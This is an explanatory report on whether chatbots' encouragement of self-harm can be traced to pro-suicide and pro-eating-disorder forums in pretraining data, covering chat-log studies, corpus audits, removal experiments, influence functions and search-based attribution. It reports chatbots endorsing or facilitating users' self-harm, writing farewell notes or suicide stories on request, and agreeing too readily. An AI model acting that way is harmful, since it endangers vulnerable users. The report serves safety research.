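# Tracing a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm to specific communities in its pretraining data

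## What it would take to trace an output to a forum

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text. Developers build these models from huge collections of writing, most of it copied from the public web, which includes forums whose members promote suicide or eating disorders. Chatbots have occasionally encouraged users to harm themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and other developers face lawsuits over the deaths of people who had discussed suicide with AI systems. Chatbots may have learned to encourage self-harm from these forums, but this is hard to show, partly because a chatbot goes through several kinds of training before the public uses it, and partly because the harmful replies are now rare.

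### From web pages to a chatbot

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The developer gathers a corpus (the body of training text), splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and has the model predict each of the trillions of tokens from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give slightly more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The procedure doesn't label text as good or bad advice, so the model learns to predict a forum post in the same way as a paragraph from a medical textbook.

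Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a despairing message laid out as a forum thread, the model writes a plausible next post. What it writes depends on how threads that began similarly continued in its pretraining data.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example dialogues, then on preference data (judgements about which of two replies is better), and then usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, these are scored automatically, and training strengthens the tendencies behind the high-scoring ones. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it acts directly on how the model answers a user. It can suppress replies that the base model would have written, and it can create habits that the model did not learn from any web page, such as agreeing too easily.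 If a reply endorses a user's wish to die, its knowledge of the subject might come from a forum and its approving tone from post-training, but a reader cannot identify these sources from the text of the reply.

### Encouragement in real and simulated conversations

Self-harm encouragement means a reply that endorses, urges or helps self-harm, suicide or disordered eating by the user. Discussing the subject does not count, nor does acknowledging someone's pain, which clinicians often recommend. Leaving out a helpline is a separate and more common failure. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

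*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at real cases. It covers the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all, and uses a language model to label each message for 28 features. Two researchers then read the 81 user messages that the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. After those 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

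The count of seven is small and uncertain. The researchers hand-checked all the suicidal messages from users, but only a sample of the labels on the chatbot's messages. The labeller flagged 106 chatbot messages as facilitating self-harm. Ten of these were in the sample, and a majority of human raters agreed with the label on three. Raters could not tell whether one disputed message, about a mystical resurrection, concerned the user's own death. If the same proportion held for all 106, about 32 would be genuine, though a sample of ten is compatible with anything from roughly 7 to 69. The participants were also volunteers who had come to harm, many of them from a support group, and 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The logs show that the behaviour happens in long, troubled conversations, but they can't be used to estimate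 how common it is among users at large.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models would reply in the same conversations, using 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users. The model under test receives the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, a second model scores it, and the next test starts again from the original transcript. The share of replies that facilitated harm, counting self-harm and violence together, ranged from 0.0% for three configurations of GPT-5.4 to 11.6% for a version of Grok 4.20, compared with 11.7% for the original replies. Some of that improvement comes from how the researchers selected the conversations. They picked them for their bad replies, so a second set of replies was bound to look better, and GPT-4o's own rate was 6.7% when they ran it again.

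Adding 350 messages of earlier conversation also raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user voiced suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%. For active facilitation of harm, Moore and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of extra length from zero. The model's parameters, and everything it absorbed from its corpus, were the same in the short and long tests, so the eleven-point rise in failures to discourage self-harm shows that the conversation affects the model's behaviour too, whatever pretraining contributes.

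A broader sample has to come from simulation. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation on 31 August 2026 with more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The evaluation found "almost no instances" of the recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide.

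The remaining cases tend to look like help with a task. A user asks for a short story about a suicide, the details match the user's own situation, and the model writes it. Or a user asks for farewell notes to family, and the model writes those. Axios added that support and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, with the model urging the user to seek help and then supplying the requested text. Whether such a story counts as encouragement is a judgement call, and Transluce treats it as a grey area. This matters for tracing because a story written on request has an obvious source in the ordinary training of assistants to do as users ask, so there is much less reason to look for a forum behind it.

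Transluce's simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, but not eating disorders. The pattern of risk may differ for eating disorders, because a dangerous request can look like an ordinary request for dietary advice. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants help planning a severely restricted diet, which an obliging assistant treats as a planning problem.

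Even rare failures reach people when a chatbot is widely used. More than 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts or mental distress, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires* (2026). If one in 10,000 of them received an encouraging reply, that would be more than 120 people a week. At that rate, a researcher who tested ChatGPT with 10,000 simulated users would expect to see one such reply.

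### Forums that promote and forums that support

Members of pro-suicide forums present suicide as a legitimate choice, often as a right. They share plans and information about means, and when someone says they intend to die, others respond with approval or good wishes. Members tend to be hostile to suggestions to see a doctor or tell a relative. In pro-eating-disorder communities, often called "pro-ana" (for anorexia) and "pro-mia" (for bulimia), members treat the illness as an identity or an achievement. They set one another targets, post pictures of very thin bodies as inspiration, and trade advice on concealment.

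Support forums discuss the same subjects under different rules. Moderators delete discussion of methods, and the people who reply have often been through a crisis themselves and describe what got them out of it. *Q&A* (Beck and Singer, 2026) discusses an autumn 2020 Reddit thread that drew thousands of responses and became the material for a study of why people decide against suicide.

Both kinds of forum use mostly the same vocabulary, and even their opening posts may be alike, because someone in despair can write much the same message in either place. The replies differ, and that difference matters most for a system that learns to predict the next piece of text, because one forum supplies thousands of examples in which approval follows despair and the other supplies thousands in which a plea to wait follows it. Counting the pages that mention suicide cannot separate the two kinds of forum.

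A forum's name also doesn't establish what each of its pages contains. Some pro-suicide forums have boards for people who want to recover, moderators of support forums miss some harmful posts, and journalists quote harmful posts to condemn them. Researchers who remove a forum from a corpus therefore remove some benign pages and leave behind some harmful text that other sites have copied.

### Four claims

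People who say a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm "comes from" a forum may mean different things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim, presence, is that the forum's pages were in the training data. Anyone can search an open corpus for them, and researchers can measure how much of this material public corpora contain. The developers of the leading chatbots do not publish their corpora, so outsiders can only infer whether the pages were included. The other claims all require presence, but presence alone shows very little, because a web corpus contains billions of pages and nearly all of them have no detectable effect on any particular reply.

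The next requirement is that the output resemble the forum's pages in wording or attitude. A long passage reproduced word for word is good evidence that the model saw that passage somewhere, but encouragement of self-harm rarely takes that form. Its phrases are short and common, and they also occur in novels, song lyrics and news reports. Sometimes a user who has spent time on the forum writes in its idiom, and the model is only matching the user's style.

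A claim of estimated influence goes further because it concerns the model itself. It is based on high scores for the forum's pages from a training data attribution method, which estimates how much each training document contributed to an output. The strength of the claim depends on how well those scores predict what the model would do if it were trained without those pages.

The removal effect is the change in the model's behaviour when someone retrains it without the forum and holds everything else fixed. Claiming such an effect is a causal claim in the ordinary experimental sense. It implies that the forum was present in the training data, but not that the harmful replies resemble its posts, because a forum might raise the rate of such replies without any of them echoing a post.

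Even a solid removal effect does not show a family whether the forum caused the harmful replies in one particular conversation. If removing the forum cuts the rate of harmful replies by a quarter, then the forum accounts for about a quarter of them in aggregate, but the experiment does not identify which ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they can show that a pollutant raised the number of cancers in a town but cannot tell any one patient that it caused theirs.

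### Measuring a removal effect

Let D be the full training data and F the forum's pages. Let r be the rate of harmful replies, meaning the share of test prompts to which the model gives a reply that a judge marks as encouragement. Then

removal effect of F = r(D) − r(D without F)

A positive number means that the model trained with the forum produces more harmful replies. If the claim is about a chatbot and not just a base model, the experimenters have to put both models through identical post-training before they measure r. Otherwise they measure the forum's effect on the base model and have to guess its effect on the chatbot.

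The subtraction also includes side effects of removing the forum. The corpus is smaller, so the model either trains for fewer steps or repeats other text, and the remaining documents arrive in a different order. A slightly weaker model may write vaguer replies, and a judge may mark fewer of them as harmful for that reason alone. The experiment therefore needs a control, a third model trained without C, a random sample of other text the same size as the forum. The informative comparison is then r(D without C) − r(D without F), because both models have lost the same amount of data.

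For a single forum that makes up a few thousandths of one percent of a corpus, the amount of text removed hardly matters, and the control mainly shows how much r varies between retraining runs. The amount matters a lot when a filter removes several percent of the corpus. Researchers could also run a sharper control by removing an equal amount of text from support forums. If the rate then fell just as far, the model's exposure to the subject would be the likelier explanation, and text promoting self-harm would probably add little.

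Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) carried out the core of this design on much milder material in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, and split the corpus into text that contained it and text that did not. They trained one model on the whole corpus and a second, from the same starting parameters, only on the text without the property. Using pairs of sentences that differed only in the property, they then checked that the full model gave the correct sentence the higher probability and that the second model did not. They did not treat the removed text as the source of what the full model had learned until a pair had passed this check.

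Sindlinger and colleagues set out two conditions for this kind of tracing to work. Researchers must be able to find the property by filtering, and it must come from specific documents rather than a combination of many. A fact like the capital of Poland meets both conditions fairly well, but encouragement of self-harm may meet neither. Filters misclassify discussion of self-harm as promotion and vice versa, and the behaviour could arise from general agreeableness plus general knowledge of suicide, each spread over millions of pages.

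A forum may have contributed to a behaviour even if removing it from the training data has no effect. In a 2024 experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, Misra and Mahowald deleted every example of phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. If either of two forums would have been enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributed.

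### How many prompts, and how many training runs

Suppose a model trained on the full corpus gives harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 independent prompts, and a model trained without the forum gives them to 15 of 1,000. That drop from 2.0% to 1.5%, a quarter of the original rate, sounds substantial.

It is well within chance. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n, and for a difference between two models the variances add:

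standard error = √(0.020 × 0.980/1,000 + 0.015 × 0.985/1,000) ≈ 0.0059

The standard error is 0.59 percentage points, so the observed difference of 0.50 is less than one standard error. By convention, researchers want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, so this result doesn't show whether the difference is real.

Adding prompts reduces the standard error slowly, because it falls with the square root of their number. Reducing it to 0.25 points, so that a difference of 0.50 equals two standard errors, takes about 5,500 prompts per model. If the true difference is exactly 0.50 points, an experiment of this size will measure a difference above two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 11,000 prompts per model.

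The rate in this example is also high for a current model. If a model encourages self-harm in one reply per thousand, and removal again cuts the rate by a quarter, the experiment needs about 112,000 prompts per model to reach two standard errors. An imperfect judge also increases the number of prompts needed. If the judge wrongly flags an extra three replies in every hundred from both models, the measured rates in the original example become 5.0% and 4.5%. The difference is unchanged, but the noise around it grows, so the experiment needs about 14,500 prompts per model instead of 5,500. The share of flags that are false is still lower here than in the chat-log study, where raters rejected seven of ten.

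The prompts also have to be independent, which a thousand rewordings of 20 scenarios are not. Real transcripts have the same problem, since the 12,591 messages in DelusionEval come from 18 people.

All of this concerns the noise from sampling replies, but training adds noise too. Two models trained on the same corpus, with different random starting values or a different order of documents, will have slightly different rates of harmful replies, and testing more prompts does not reduce that difference. If the rate varies between such models with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, then with 5,500 prompts per model the standard error of the difference is about 0.49 points, almost as large as the effect. The researchers would need four training runs with the forum and four without it for the effect to be two standard errors again. That is affordable for a small research model, but even one extra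 pretraining run of a commercial chatbot to study a single forum is hard to imagine.

### What an influence function computes

The expense of retraining is the reason for influence functions. An influence function estimates, from one finished model, how its output would change if a training document had counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians devised the idea in the 1970s to study how single data points sway an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. In the form that Sindlinger and colleagues give, the influence of a training document z on a query q (here, a harmful reply together with the conversation before it) is

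I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The lower the loss on a reply, the more probable the reply. The query gradient, ∇L(q), is a list of the rates at which the loss on the harmful reply would change as each parameter increased. The document gradient, ∇L(z), is the corresponding list for the training document. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, after applying H⁻¹.

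H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. One document can barely shift the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the corpus holds them in place, but the same push moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the document's push by the inverse of H accounts for this difference and gives an estimate of how far the document moved the parameters.

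If a model has one parameter, with a query gradient of −0.5, a document gradient of −0.4 and a curvature of 2, the score is (−0.5) × (1/2) × (−0.4) = 0.1. The score is positive because raising the parameter would make both texts more probable, so training on the document also made the reply more probable. In a corpus of a million documents, each has a weight of one millionth, so removing this one would raise the loss on the reply by about 0.0000001. Removing ten thousand forum pages with the same score would raise the loss by 0.001, making that exact reply about 0.1% less probable than before, for example 1.998% instead of 2.0%.

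The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction and the Hessian is therefore positive definite. Large language models break these assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks often have flat or downward-curving directions and that developers rarely train them to convergence. The standard fixes make the Hessian invertible, but they also change what the score estimates. Computing the exact inverse is infeasible anyway, because a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. Every practical method therefore uses an approximation, and only experiments can show how accurate those approximations are at the scale of pretraining.

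The formula describes an infinitesimal change in the weight of one document. Adding up the scores of a forum's ten thousand pages also assumes that their effects are separate and additive, but forum pages repeat one another. Removing one page may have no effect while its near-copies remain, and removing all of them may have a large effect, in which case the sum of the individual scores is too low.

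The formula is harder to apply to chatbots than to the small test models because it takes its curvature and gradients at a single point, for a single training objective. Post-training moves a chatbot's parameters away from where pretraining alone would have left them, so they are no longer at a minimum of the pretraining loss. The formula fits the base model better, but the base model may never have given the harmful reply that researchers want to trace. Each score also applies only to the probability of one particular text, while the rate r adds up every harmful reply that the model might give to every prompt, most of which nobody has written down. A forum with a high score for one notorious reply might therefore have little effect on r.

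## How much self-harm content web training data holds

Presence is the easiest of the four claims to check, at least for corpora that anyone can download. Most of them start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, which supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The director wants users to do their own filtering, since someone measuring hate speech, for example, needs the hate speech left in. Each crawl is limited to about three billion pages. Software chooses them largely by how closely other sites link to a domain, so a forum becomes more likely to enter the archive when newspapers link to it, even if they do so to condemn it.

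Developers rarely train on the raw archive. Two widely used filtered versions are C4, which Google built from a single 2019 crawl, and FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face built from 96 crawls.

### What Microsoft's audit counted

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The prompt covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, topical if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and toxic if it promotes it. In the self-inflicted harm category, recovery programmes and clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical, while pro-anorexia communities and pages that romanticise suicide methods are toxic. Instructions for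 substance abuse also count as toxic, so the category is somewhat wider than self-harm and disordered eating.

The shares of pages with each label for self-inflicted harm were:

| Corpus | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| C4 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| FineWeb | 1.3% | 1.6% |

At the same 0.9% rate, a crawl of three billion pages would contain about 27 million toxic pages of this kind. In FineWeb, self-inflicted harm was the largest toxic category, ahead of sexual content and illegal activity at 0.9% each.

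Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation together accounted for 91% of the toxic pages in this category, but Mendu and colleagues don't separate the two. The 91% could include pages that aren't from forums where strangers encourage each other to self-harm, such as advertisements for crash diets and blog posts by people who want to die.

### How accurate the labels are

To test the prompt, two experts independently labelled 491 pages. For toxic self-inflicted harm, the prompt had a precision of 0.59 (the experts agreed with 59% of its flags) and a recall of 0.83 (it flagged 83% of the pages the experts considered toxic). There were only 12 such pages, so the scores are consistent with 10 correct flags, 7 false alarms and 2 missed pages.

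These scores allow a rough correction. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision takes out the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed pages:

true share = 0.9% × 0.59 / 0.83 ≈ 0.64%

The same correction gives 0.28% for C4 and 1.14% for FineWeb. The correction is very uncertain because it relies on so few examples. Ten correct flags out of 17 are consistent with a true precision between about 0.33 and 0.82, and ten pages found out of 12 are consistent with a true recall between about 0.52 and 0.98. Combining the extremes gives a true share for Common Crawl of between 0.3% and 1.4%.

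The 491 pages are also not a random sample. Mendu and colleagues began with a million Common Crawl pages, used a broader prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might involve any of the harms, and drew a stratified sample from these to cover every topic. They then added some unrelated pages. Borderline pages are therefore much more common in the evaluation set than on the web. The prompt wrongly flagged seven of the 479 pages that were not toxic in this category, a rate of about 1.5%. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary pages must be lower, because it flagged only 0.9% of Common Crawl in total.

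The false-alarm rate on the web is therefore probably lower, but the precision is not necessarily higher. Borderline pages are rarer in a raw crawl than in the evaluation set, which raises precision, but toxic pages are rarer too, which lowers it. Precision may also differ between corpora, because FineWeb's share of topical pages is three times that of Common Crawl, and the prompt most easily misclassifies pages that quote harmful text to report on it. Experts could estimate the precision for each corpus to within about five percentage points by reading a random 400 of the roughly 9,000 pages that the prompt flagged in Common Crawl and a random 400 of those it flagged in FineWeb.

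Mendu and colleagues also trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 pages labelled by the prompt. For toxic self-inflicted harm, it has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the prompt. The higher score doesn't show that HarmFormer is more accurate, because it measures agreement with the prompt, while the prompt's score measures agreement with the experts. A classifier that reproduced all the prompt's labels, including the wrong ones, would score 1.0. On a separate test set from OpenAI, which combines self-harm with sexual, hateful and violent text, HarmFormer scored 0.73 and the prompt 0.80. The prevalence figures come from the prompt, so HarmFormer's 0.88 doesn't make them more reliable.

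### Why FineWeb holds more than the raw crawl

The filtered corpus has a larger toxic share than the archive it came from, most likely because the filters remove a larger proportion of other pages than of toxic ones. Suppose that 10,000 raw pages include 90 toxic ones, and that a filter discards half of all the pages but only ten of the toxic ones. The toxic share rises from 0.9% to 1.6%, although the number of toxic pages falls to 80. Labelling errors may also account for some of the gap. Chance cannot explain it, because in a million random pages the standard error at these rates is only about 0.01 percentage points.

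*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes rules against pages with many short lines, many repeated lines or few lines that end in punctuation. Such rules remove menus, product lists and spam but keep diet blogs and long forum posts. Mendu and colleagues found more shopping pages in Common Crawl, and more news and health pages in the two filtered corpora. The share of pages classed as topical for self-inflicted harm rose even more steeply than the share classed as toxic, as one would expect if the filters favour writing on the subject in general.

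Repeated copies of the same page may add to the total. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a thread that stayed online for years can appear many times. It is unknown whether self-harm pages stay online longer than other pages.

C4's lower figure is harder to explain. Mendu and colleagues write that both filtered corpora exclude pages by hateful and sexual keywords, but Penedo and colleagues describe no such step for FineWeb. C4 does drop every page that contains a word from a list aimed mainly at pornography, which probably removes some self-harm pages too. It also deletes lines that don't end in punctuation, as many lines in casually typed forum posts don't. Penedo and colleagues left that rule out of FineWeb because it removed around 30% of all tokens. The audit does not test how much either rule contributed to C4's lower figure.

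### What blocklists and default filters remove

FineWeb's only harm-related filter is a blocklist of web addresses that targets pornography. Toxic sexual content makes up 0.9% of FineWeb but 2.2% of Common Crawl, so the blocklist probably removes some of it.

FineWeb took part of its filtering from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) says it judged pages by address rather than content because word lists had removed legal and medical pages from other corpora, and classifiers tended to remove too much writing by minorities. RefinedWeb's blocklist is a selection from Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), which sort websites into more than 60 categories, from astrology to bomb-making. None of the categories is for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. RefinedWeb used ten of them, and about 99% of the entries in those ten are erotic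 or pornographic sites. In a test on 832 million pages, the blocklist matched 0.73%. A pro-suicide forum could be on it only if someone had filed the forum under another category, such as chat sites.

Some lists cover self-harm. For example, the web filter in Microsoft's Edge browser can block a category of sites that promote self-harm.

Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open model OLMo 3, went through similar filtering on a larger scale. Its makers started with 252.6 billion pages from 104 crawls, blocked spam and adult sites by address, and applied rules about length, symbols, repetition and language. These steps removed 84.6% of the pages, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes no filter for toxicity or self-harm in this pipeline.

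The original corpus in the series did have such a filter, as *Dolma* (2024) describes, but it probably did little about this kind of text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) lists its classifier among those trained to detect hate speech, and a warm, approving reply to a suicidal post may contain no abuse. Such tools can also miss many toxic pages. On Mendu and colleagues' evaluation set, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, caught only 51% of them across all five harms.

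Dolma 3's makers then chose pages by topic and quality. They gave extra weight to science and software, and scored pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included question-and-answer threads and chatbot dialogues. A fluent forum exchange might score well even if its advice was harmful. They repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped many others, leaving 3.15 billion web pages in the final mix. *Olmo 3* does not report how this selection affected self-harm pages, whose share of the final mix could be higher or lower than their share of the pool.

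### Pages are not communities

The audit labels pages but gives no counts by site, so its toxic pages might come from thousands of blogs and diet sites or mostly from a few large forums. Pages from the same forum can also get different labels, since a recovery board on a pro-suicide site would count as topical.

A random sample is a poor way to find one forum. If a forum had 30,000 pages in a crawl of three billion, a sample of a million pages would contain about ten of them. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) object to sampling for this reason in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* and index whole corpora instead. Their system stores each page's address with its text and searches 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German pages in under two seconds. Indexing a full English crawl from FineWeb took less than nine hours.

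Researchers with such an index and a list of known forums could count the pages from each. Compiling the list would be harder than running the search, because forums close, change address and get copied elsewhere. Neither the audit nor Altemir Marinas and colleagues' report gives a count of pro-suicide or pro-eating-disorder forums by domain or by subreddit (a single community on Reddit), and nor do the accounts of how FineWeb, RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 filter the web, though one may exist elsewhere. Without such a count, the audit's percentages support the claim that the data contains harmful pages of this general kind, but not that it contains pages from a particular forum.

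The amount of a forum's text in a training dataset has to be counted directly, because it can't be inferred from the forum's size. Common Crawl takes only a sample of the pages on any site, and some large social platforms, including Facebook, block it. RefinedWeb excludes all of Reddit's main domain to avoid overlap with other corpora.

### How base models continue self-harm text

Mendu and colleagues also tested how models continue the start of such a page. They took 10,376 snippets from the pages in their audit and used a prompt to split each one where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continued the openings, and the researchers used the labelling prompt to judge the results. For self-inflicted harm, the results were toxic for 2.5% of safe openings, 14.8% of safe and topical openings combined, and 72.0% of toxic openings.

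The 72.0% overstates how much toxic content the models added, because each opening was labelled together with its continuation, so a harmless continuation of a toxic opening could still count as toxic. The 2.5% is not a rate for everyday use, since the openings were cut at risky points. All three figures depend on a labeller with a precision of 0.59 on web pages.

Even so, the rate depended heavily on the opening. Safe openings pull down the 14.8% figure, so the rate after topical openings alone must be higher, at least about six times the rate after safe ones. The models and their training data were the same throughout, so the difference reflects how base models usually imitate the text they are given.

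The models must have learned to write these continuations during pretraining, but the benchmark cannot show which pages they learned from. Novels, news reports and support forums contain despairing passages too, and the developers of all three model families keep their corpora private. Training models on filtered and unfiltered data could measure what toxic pages contribute, but Mendu and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

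## Matching a chatbot's words to documents in the corpus

When a chatbot encourages self-harm and its training corpus is public, an investigator can search the corpus for the words of the reply. A search takes far less computation than retraining and finds pages that people can read, but it can show only that those pages resemble the reply.

### Searching trillions of tokens for a phrase

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's reply with all of that data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including post-training data.

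Scanning the whole corpus for every reply would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The array lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all the occurrences of a phrase sit side by side, like words with the same opening letters in a dictionary. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the reply, the tool finds where the text from that word onward would fall in the sorted list. The longest match starts at one of the two positions listed on either side of that place. Each step of the search halves the remaining range, so about 40 steps are enough.

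OLMoTrace repeats this search from every position in the reply. It keeps a span only if it consists of whole words, doesn't run past the end of a sentence or line, and isn't part of a longer match. It then discards most of these spans, keeping the 0.05 × L with the lowest unigram probability, where L is the number of tokens in the reply. For a reply of 450 tokens, it keeps 23. A span's unigram probability is the product of its tokens' frequencies in the training data. Six tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹². Three such tokens plus one that occurs once in ten million give 10⁻¹³, so the shorter span with the rare token ranks higher.

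For each remaining span, the tool retrieves up to ten documents, picking ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans and repeated documents, then ranks the documents with BM25, a keyword formula that researchers also use as a baseline for influence functions. The user sees the reply with its matching spans highlighted, beside a list of documents marked as high, medium or low relevance. The process takes about 4.5 seconds.

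Two of these steps could mislead someone tracing a self-harm reply. The BM25 query includes the user's message as well as the reply, so a despairing message moves pages about despair to the top of the list, whether or not they influenced the reply. The random choice of ten documents can also leave out a forum that contains the phrase. If 1% of the pages containing a phrase come from one forum, ten random pages have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one of them. Liu and colleagues note that most spans occur ten times or fewer, but stock phrases of comfort or approval are likely to be exceptions, if they pass the filter for rare spans.

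The paper warns that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output. It defends the approach with the heuristic that documents with overlapping wording are likely to be influential, but doesn't test this. Its evaluation measures topical relevance, and GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents to be on topic.

The tool has proved useful as a source of leads. Its lead researcher told VentureBeat that it had exposed poor post-training data in OLMo 2. Ai2 has since connected it to OLMo 3, according to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

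Exact search misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Newer search tools tolerate changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) reports finding approximate matches in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for 95% of queries. Such a tool would help trace a paraphrased passage, but for a common sentiment it would mostly return more candidates.

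### Resemblance and cause

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the two ideas separate definitions. Corroborative attribution compares a document s with a passage y from the reply. In its simplest form,

match(y, s) = 1 if s contains y word for word, and 0 otherwise.

The model does not appear in this formula. If a person had typed the same reply, the same documents would match it.

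Contributive attribution compares two models, one trained on the full data D and the other on D without s. One version measures how much the loss on the reply changes:

contribution(s) = loss on y without s − loss on y with s

Worledge and colleagues also propose comparing the replies of two models, one trained with a document and one trained without it. The document contributed to a harmful reply if the model trained without it does not give a reply with the same content. The removal effect uses the same kind of comparison, but it leaves out a whole forum and measures the change in the rate of harmful replies.

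A document can match the chatbot's words perfectly and still have contributed nothing to them, for example because fifty other sites carry the same text. Matching can also miss documents that did contribute. Thousands of dialogues in which an assistant goes along with whatever the user proposes might make a model more likely to approve of a suicide plan, even if none of them mentions suicide.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's ability to reproduce a passage depends on exact copies in its training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained the models from scratch, but the new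 models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. The researchers searched the data for a few of the passages that were still completed and found near-copies of each. When they deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and much of the text the models still completed was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

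When a chatbot produces a long passage, the pages that closely resemble it are usually, as a group, its cause, though the model may have produced the passage without any single one of them. This result is much weaker evidence about the source of a short sentence of encouragement, because a model can compose one without having memorised anything.

### Ranking documents by support

A support forum and a pro-suicide forum share most of their vocabulary, so a useful search has to distinguish a page that supports what a reply says from one that only covers the same subject. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark for this problem in *DataDignity*. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist, then further trained nine open models on the articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked these nine models questions about the articles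 and tested whether each search method could find the source of each reply.

The benchmark also contains "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that matches only on topic will rank these as highly as the real source.

Li and colleagues compared their own ranker with eleven standard search methods. They trained the ranker on pairs of replies and sources, with anti-documents among the wrong answers, and it can use the model's internal activations as well as the text. It placed a correct document in the top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with an average of 37.3% for the best standard method for each model and style of question. Its success rate was 77.2% on plainly worded questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones. The test searched a few thousand articles and their variants rather than billions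 of pages.

They describe a high rank as evidence of support within the documents searched, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". Their benchmark gives some causal assurance because it uses invented facts, and a model that correctly states one almost certainly learned it from the article containing it or a rewritten version. A ranking of ordinary web pages doesn't give this assurance, because a model could have learned to approve of a suicide plan from many different pages.

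### Naming the right dataset without knowing the cause

Another approach is to train the model to name its own source. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, gave each of five fine-tuning datasets a tag and trained the model on two versions of every example. One was the ordinary question and answer. The other had a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training loss was

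L = L(ordinary) + β × L(debug)

where β sets the weight of the second version. After training, a developer who adds the marker to a question gets the answer followed by a tag.

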